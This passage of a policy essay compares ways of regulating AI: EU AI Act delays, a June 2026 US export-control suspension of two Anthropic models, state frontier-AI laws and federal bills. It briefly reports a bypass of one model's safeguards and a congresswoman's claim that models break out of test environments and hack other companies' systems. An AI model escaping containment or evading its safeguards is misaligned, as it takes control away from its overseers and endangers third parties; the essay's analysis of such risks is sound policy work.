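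In the small model, postponing a safeguard sets the skip rate to 100%, even if firms are willing to comply. With the figures used earlier, the ban leaves 0.38 of the harm and a permission whose safeguard 10% of firms skip leaves 0.28, so the permission protects better once the safeguard starts. But if the safeguard starts 16 months late, the permission leaves 0.62 more harm per user than the ban in each of those months. After that, it leaves 0.10 less per month, so it would need more than eight years to make up the difference.

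This overstates the loss, because other laws remain in force. Police may still process biometric data only when strictly necessary, and employers must still comply with the GDPR. But the Act's own safeguards protect nobody until they apply, and EU law does not yet require police to ask a judge before tracing a suspect through recordings, or developers to test their hiring software to the Act's standards.

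The delay also weakens the safeguards on the exceptions to the ban. Where a country allows live face recognition, the systems are subject to the high-risk duties on accuracy and testing, but those duties are postponed. A judge can therefore authorise a live search with software that has not yet had to meet the Act's accuracy requirements. In its guidelines, the Commission tells police to carry out the impact assessment in the meantime, even though the article that describes it does not yet apply.

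Enforcement of the bans also started slowly. Regulators could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2025, six months after they took effect. Member states had to designate their authorities by the same date, but a year later the omnibus still cited delays in setting them up. It is unclear whether any authority has brought a case under Article 5. Even if there have been no cases, that would not show that firms and police obey the bans, because a passer-by can't tell whether a camera is running face recognition, and many employees would not know that software was rating their voices.

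Still, a ban can deter a cautious firm before any regulator is ready, since the firm doesn't need a technical standard to know it must stop. Safeguards such as accuracy testing are harder to carry out before someone has decided what counts as accurate. The EU could have closed the gap by banning each high-risk use until its safeguards took effect, much as Article 5 keeps live searches unlawful in any country that hasn't passed a law allowing them. But that would have barred police from using software to search recordings for a missing girl until at least December 2027.

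## What happened when the US required a licence for two AI models?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners by letter from accessing two AI models, and the ban took effect the same evening. The EU, by contrast, took more than three years to write its AI bans into a statute and then gave firms six months to prepare. The US ban covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude chatbot. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The ban lasted 18 days.

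### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", and the Director of the National Security Agency would decide, using classified tests. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose.

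Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" also authorises agencies to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause limits only what agencies may do under section 3, which set up the review. Section 5 preserves the powers they already have under other laws, so Commerce could require a licence under export law without contradicting the text, although a developer might reasonably have taken the clause as a promise that no licence would be required.

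### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, as Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
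|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreigners | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations | Nobody | The listed organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | The public, from 1 July | The listed organisations, with more to follow |

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's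 employees.

The government acted after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that publicly available models from other companies could find the same software flaws. It argued that if Commerce applied the same standard to everyone, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process, but that this directive did not follow one.

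Anthropic later tested weaker models, including some from OpenAI and one from China, and reported that they could do the same work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, and outsiders can't compare it with the government's evaluation, which remains unpublished. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had assessed the risk independently, according to S&P Global (2026). He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit within Commerce. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and the improved safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards on a very capable model may still leave more risk than a government will accept.

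On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* that the exemption included the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes some sense, because Commerce could vet a list of named organisations but not the general public.

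Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised to let the government test its most capable models and their safeguards before release, to report serious misuse and ways around the safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. It also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

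### The two legal grounds

Commerce used an is-informed letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single firm immediately. According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the export regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

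Both grounds raise difficulties. Four House members from both parties asked in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one for is-informed letters. The second ground fits the order poorly because it concerns a small group of countries, while the order covered every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce identified no military intelligence use that the models would serve. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the claim of risk some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for turning that risk into a worldwide requirement.

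### Is using a model over the internet an export?

When a programmer in Toronto uses Fable 5, she sends a request to a data centre and gets back an answer. She never receives the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its source code. The US Commerce Department nevertheless treated access like hers as an export.

Export law can apply even when nothing is shipped. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, called a "deemed export". But the technology must be "released", and BIS had long held that using software over the internet is not a release. It took this view in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. The House bill to bring remote access under export control also suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

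Commerce's best reply is that giving a foreigner access to a model amounts to giving away part of the technology, because a rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the same regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chat session a release if the possibility of reconstructing source code doesn't make object code one.

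The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that an individual answer could instead count as controlled technology if somebody needed it to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Commerce's letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers. Commerce seems to have the weaker legal arguments, though no court has ruled on them.

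On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company whose programmers include Canadians working in Canada, sued the US government. It told the court that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argues that the order exceeded both the 2018 Act and the emergency powers law behind many US sanctions, and breached the general statute on agency procedure. It also asked for a preliminary injunction, as MLex reports in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

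No court had ruled on Legion's lawsuit by early December. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. If the court dismisses the case for that reason, Commerce could use the same legal theory in its next letter. BIS's November rule on rented chips largely avoids the issue, because it ties the licence to chips that somebody actually ships.

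### OpenAI's staged release

When OpenAI was about to release a new model, GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to begin with a small group of partners approved by the government, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios says this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

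OpenAI complied on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default". About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The list was not public, and other companies could not apply, according to the law firm Steptoe in *The Weekly Inference*. After CAISI tested the model, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch (*Scoop*, 2026). GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

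A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

The official was legally right. Commerce had sent OpenAI no letter, so there was no prohibition to lift and OpenAI could have launched to everyone on 26 June. But it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best products in an evening. Henry and colleagues predict that stop power will lead a firm to gather evidence before launch, but they assume the firm knows how much evidence will satisfy the regulator. OpenAI had no published threshold, so the safest way to find out whether the government would object was to ask and wait, as a firm does when it needs a licence.

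### The framework and the September pledges

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with several large companies, but Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. The tests and the threshold for coverage are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, according to The Next Web, but the administration is still withholding it.

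The framework is known only through people who attended the briefings. They told Axios, in another *Scoop* (2026), that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A later order could not withdraw these models, because people who have downloaded one can keep running it whatever the government tells its developer.

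Secrecy weakens a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that companies outside the briefings may not join because they know too little about it. Smaller laboratories have complained too, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear whether a company in the scheme could share its models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*.

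In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate accord with the White House. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, is not among them. The accord contained four safety commitments without dates, and the White House published the dates on 3 December. As Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to do the following by 31 December 2026:

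- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet the deadline even if the first audit took two years.

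These commitments resemble the safeguards in a conditional permission, but a company that breaks the accord breaks no law. Even though New York's employers faced a fine for skipping the bias audit, many apparently skipped it or kept it private. But the accord has only six signatories, all of them heavily watched, and each knows what Commerce did in June.

### Voluntary review or de facto licensing?

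Critics describe the result as a licensing system in all but name. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner and published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the argument most fully. Conner says no single step created such a system, but the steps together let the administration set the standards for models, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may use them. He argues that OpenAI's agreement to the staged release can't count as voluntary because the government had just punished a rival. HSF Kramer, which advises companies and has no evident political stake, also calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'".

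In testimony, Kessler, who runs BIS, stated the threat that critics had inferred. Asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward, he said laboratories were now aware that BIS could restrict the spread of their models if they skipped the executive order's pathway, S&P Global reports.

The administration argues that the order rules out mandatory licensing, that the review is a voluntary service, and that Commerce used an emergency power once, to restrict Anthropic's models because of a specific risk. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

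The two sides are partly describing different things. A licence lifts a prohibition, and American law has no general prohibition on releasing a frontier model. The government instead has stop power, which it has used once and threatened to use again. Using stop power over a few firms without a published standard can produce much the same behaviour as licensing. But a company willing to take the risk can still launch without asking, and a company that asks and gets a favourable answer has no licence to show if Commerce changes its mind the following week.

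The secrecy also makes the government's motives hard to judge. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on the military's use of its models. Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular" or an extreme concern for security. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same, but he objects that nobody outside the government can check. A president could name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, and the public might never know.

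### How well the ban worked

The June order was enforced far more effectively than most of the bans discussed so far. Anthropic obeyed within hours, whereas Clearview has kept its database for more than four years after its first European fines, and BIS took 17 months after visiting Megaspeed's site to blacklist the company. Commerce had a much easier target, because Anthropic is an American company with a great deal to lose, it could switch the models off centrally, and anyone with an account could see whether they were still running.

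But the ban stopped far more use than Commerce had forbidden. US citizens and lawful residents needed no licence, so the exempt share e was large on paper, but it was zero in practice because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality at login. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. A similar order might exempt Americans in future, but only if every user first proved their nationality.

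Some of the lost use was protective. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The small model treats excluding users only as a lost benefit, but here the ban may also have increased the harm it was meant to reduce, because defenders lost a tool while attackers kept their other tools.

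Anthropic also had no stated conditions to meet, unlike a German house-builder applying for a permit. Congress had decided nothing about AI models, and Commerce published no requirements. On 18 June, the four House members asked what would lead Commerce to lift the order and which official would decide. They requested answers by 26 June, the day Commerce issued its list of exempt organisations.

Applying for a licence would not have helped Anthropic much. At BIS's average pace in 2025, the models would have stayed off until about 13 August. BIS licences also suit a sale to a named buyer better than a service open to the whole world. Anthropic got its models back sooner by negotiating with the government, which may work less well for a small company without Anthropic's lawyers and contacts.

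The need to act quickly doesn't fully explain the lack of process. When the FDA orders a recall, it must offer the maker a hearing, and European police who start an emergency facial recognition search must ask a judge for approval within 24 hours. The law could have let Commerce act that Friday evening but required it to publish its reasons and defend them within days. Some of the bills now before Congress would require this.

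Nobody has shown how much harm the ban prevented. If Anthropic's tests are right, a foreign hacker who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help from another model that evening, but the government's unpublished assessment, if correct, means the ban closed a real gap while Anthropic built a better filter. Anthropic might have built that filter without a ban if asked. House members wanted to know whether anyone had asked before the letter went out, but no answer is public.

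## Which design do current frontier AI laws and bills choose?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all chose conditional permission for frontier AI. No frontier AI law enacted so far makes developers wait for official approval before they release a model. In Congress, one of the three leading bills would require approval before release. The other two would allow release but let the government block a dangerous model.

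Conditional permissions can differ widely. For example, either the company or the government may write the safety standard. The table therefore also shows what triggers each rule, who must act first, who sets the standard, what happens if the regulator does nothing, and whether anyone has the power to order a stop.

| Instrument | Default | Trigger | Who acts first | Who sets the safety standard | If the regulator is silent | Stop power |
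|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Conditional permission | Training with over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer publishes a safety framework | Developer | Release goes ahead | None |
| New York, RAISE as passed | Conditional permission, plus a ban on releases at unreasonable risk | Over $100 million spent on computing power for training | Developer writes a protocol and judges the risk | Developer, then a court | Release goes ahead | A court, if the attorney general sues |
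| New York, RAISE as amended | Conditional permission | Much as in California | Developer publishes a framework | Developer | Release goes ahead | None |
| Illinois | Conditional permission | Developing frontier models | Developer publishes a framework | Mainly the developer | Release goes ahead | None among its main duties |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Conditional permission | Strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developer notifies the Commission and assesses risks | The Act in outline, then a code and the developer | Release goes ahead | European Commission |
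| Revised FRONTIER Act | Conditional permission | Frontier models | Developer, checked by independent verifiers | No binding federal standard | Release goes ahead | Federal government |
| MONITOR Act | Default prohibition with licences | Release of an advanced model | Developer seeks approval | Regulator, relying on independent verifiers | Release waits, unless silence counts as approval | Federal government |
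| SAFE AI Act draft | Conditional permission | Use inside or outside the company | Government evaluators test the model | Government | Depends on whether a late test holds up release | Commerce Secretary |
| Amodei's plan | Conditional permission with temporary bans | Training, internal use and release near the frontier | Developer assesses; government or licensed testers check | Legislature, through capability thresholds | The waiting period runs out by itself | Government, over releases and training |
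| Statement on Superintelligence | Default prohibition | Developing superintelligence | Whoever wants the ban lifted | Scientists and the public | The ban stays | No enforcer named |

### Three states that ask for disclosure

California first tried a stricter bill, SB 1047 (2024), which would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on better evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the state bills that followed emphasized transparency more and liability less. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* attributes SB 53's "trust, but verify" approach to an expert group that Newsom had convened.

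SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model it releases. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A developer that violates its published framework breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year.

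The law sets the topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the company. Suppose one developer promises never to release a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and another promises only to weigh that danger against the model's benefits. If both release models that could give such help, the first has broken the law, but the second may not have. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, though a vague framework may embarrass them in front of customers and employees.

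The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. The harm must come from a single incident and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model helped 60 unconnected poisoners kill one person each, the 60 deaths would not legally count as a catastrophe. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 draft in Congress left out the single-incident condition, though the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restored it in July.

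Supporters of disclosure argue that nobody yet knows how to write good technical standards for frontier models, and that published frameworks and incident reports will show legislators what works. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 policy framework, notes that California and New York already require a published framework and evaluations of each model's capabilities and risks. It proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators. The main objection is that under SB 53 a company may release a model it knows to be dangerous, as long as it describes the danger truthfully and follows its framework.

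Illinois has taken the same general route. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups its law with those of California and New York as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider consensus forming around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed the states' efforts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's model has spread far enough that how the state carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere.

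### The clause New York dropped

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no such provision. Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through weapons of mass destruction or through serious crimes that a model committed with little human involvement. The attorney general could ask a court for an order against the developer and for penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation.

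The clause was worded as a ban but provided for no licence and listed no exceptions. The developer would have judged the risk itself and released the model if it thought the risk reasonable, though a court might later have disagreed. In Kaplow's terms the clause was a standard, and it would have worked much like liability, except that the state could have acted before any harm occurred. It would also have given the public some protection that did not depend on the company's own promises, because a developer that fully followed a weak protocol could still have broken the law.

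Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended law takes most of its structure from SB 53. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

The amendments replaced the original text, including the deployment clause. Hochul presented the amended law as building on California's framework, which has no such clause, so that two leading technology states would share one benchmark. That explains the rewrite as a whole but not why the ban in particular was dropped. Hochul also had other reasons to accept a weaker law, since technology companies and investors had lobbied hard against the original bill and the federal government was threatening to challenge state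 AI laws.

A serious argument against the clause is that a model's danger depends partly on what strangers do with it, and a developer can't easily predict which risks a court will call unreasonable two years later. A cautious company might hold back useful models while a reckless one released its own. But courts routinely decide similar questions about carmakers and hospitals in negligence cases, and the idea has returned in Washington. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft in September 2026 that would put a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

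### The EU's permission comes with stop power

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. The AI Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

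The Act states these duties in a few broad sentences. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Each signatory defines in advance how much systemic risk it considers acceptable and commits not to proceed with a model that exceeds that limit. The company still sets its own limit, as in California, but the Commission can question it.

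The larger difference is what the Commission can do next. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An unanswered notification doesn't delay a launch, so the Commission has to notice a danger and act on it. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, another case of the EU giving older products more time.

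### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet*, a 4 December article by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put heavier duties on developers that spend the most on AI. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supported the bill. Trahan's revised version drops the override, and Obernolte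 has not formally joined it. The revised version prescribes the least of the three proposals. Independent verification organisations would examine developers, but they would have no binding federal safety standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous.

Supporters see this flexibility as a strength. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued in an endorsement of the July bill published by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Europe's experience with medical devices suggests a danger in such a market, because manufacturers can switch from a strict notified body to a lenient one.

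Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced in the Senate on 3 December, would require approval before an advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that in effect formalises the Trump administration's current approach. Under the bill, a company in Anthropic's position last June would know beforehand that it needed permission and whom to ask, which would be a considerable change. The bill is the only one of the three to prohibit release by default, although private verifiers would do the evaluating.

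In 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). OpenAI itself once advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS.

Requiring approval before release would give the regulator evidence before the public is exposed, as the FDA's review does. That protection would weaken if a regulator's failure to respond counted as approval, as it can under the German and EU rules described earlier, because an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined.

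The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 2 December, would leave less to private bodies. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only one of the three with support from both parties.

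The draft's coverage of internal use matters because some of the incidents behind these bills happened before any release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems. A licence required only for release would not have prevented that. The House members also propose civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

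The draft would go further still by letting CAISI, Commerce's AI testing unit, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how many resources the company puts into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft is therefore a conditional permission that lets an agency add prohibitions later.

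The bill's weakest point is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in March 2027, most of the safeguards would take effect in September 2028. Until then, the government would have the power to stop models but not the standards meant to guide its use, much as in June 2026.

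SAFE and its two rivals also differ on who should do the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. That advantage would shrink if the number of laboratories grew or the government could not hire enough evaluators.

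### Anthropic's October draft and Amodei's November plan

Anthropic has proposed two quite different versions of federal regulation within seven weeks. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay the independent evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

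A company spokesperson said that the draft reflected proposals Anthropic had advocated since June. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) replied that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it already was. The threshold was so high that the government could not have used this power against a model that evaluators expected to help thieves steal $600 million from a bank.

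On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a broader plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) sets out the details. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Developers would assess risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and when they released it. The government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed.

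Two of the elements work as prohibitions. Capability thresholds would stop a company from training or deploying a model that lacked matching gains in safety and security. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Evaluators would have that time to look for problems, and the ban would end without a licence if they found none or never looked. If the regulator did nothing, the speed limit would therefore delay companies less than a licensing law would, but restrain them more than SB 53 does. Much would depend on how the law defined "significantly more capable", since a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in smaller steps.

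Amodei has begun applying a milder version to Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make later models more capable, although safety work may continue. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so the company could later end them.

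### Prohibiting superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from opposite ends of American politics.

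These conditions would lift the ban for everybody at once, and no single company could satisfy them by improving its own product, so they are neither exceptions nor licences. In German legal terms, the prohibition is much closer to repressive than preventive, because even a laboratory with excellent test results would have no right to go ahead.

The argument for the ban is that superintelligence would be an extreme case of the rare catastrophe discussed earlier, where stopping most unsafe projects isn't enough. The ban would also make uncertainty about safety count against those who want to build the technology. OpenAI's leaders have accepted a little of this reasoning. They now say that laboratories should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

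Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the benefits are large and that safe development is possible. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The Statement also has a practical problem, because it is a short declaration that names nobody who could certify a scientific consensus or measure public support. Scientists might struggle to agree that a system is controllable before anyone has built something close to it. Without a procedure for settling those questions, a conditional ban could last indefinitely.

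Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed an explicitly permanent ban on superintelligence. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the September bill would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. This would give the ban an enforcer, which the Statement lacks. But if researchers solved the safety problem, Congress would have to pass a new law to lift the ban.

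### Who should write the standard?

AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that firms bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Some supporters of regulation also distrust the companies' motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants rules but objects to leaving their design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

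The charge fits some of Anthropic's proposals better than others. The October draft would have made it harder for the government to intervene, displaced some state laws and let developers pay their evaluators, which would have suited a leading laboratory. The November plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and a waiting period hurts the company in front more than the one behind it. Small start-ups would be exempt. Still, a challenger approaching the frontier would have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators just as it began to threaten the leaders, so the plan could protect incumbents even if nobody designed it to.

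*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports another objection from Sacks, who says companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that he is partly right, but it is only between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require. Amodei notes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waited 90 days alone could lose its lead. If a law made every laboratory wait, the order of the race would change much less, which is why a company might ask for one.

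Sacks would leave safety to the developers and thinks the fears are "becoming a panic", according to *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026). *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that critics of the companies' call also worry about innovation, competition and China. These worries apply most to an approval requirement, which delays every model, including the safe ones. They apply less to SB 53, which lets a developer publish its documents and launch the same day.

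Civil society groups draw the opposite lesson from their distrust of the companies. In September 2026 Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Future of Life Institute and others asked Senate leaders to have the government, not developers, set binding and enforceable safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for federal law to leave states free to go further. The existing state laws don't meet the first demand, because they let developers choose most of the standard they must meet. The revised FRONTIER Act doesn't meet it either, though it would have independent verifiers and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to the groups' position, and it would not require companies to get a licence for every release.

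## Which design could be enforced against a frontier AI developer?

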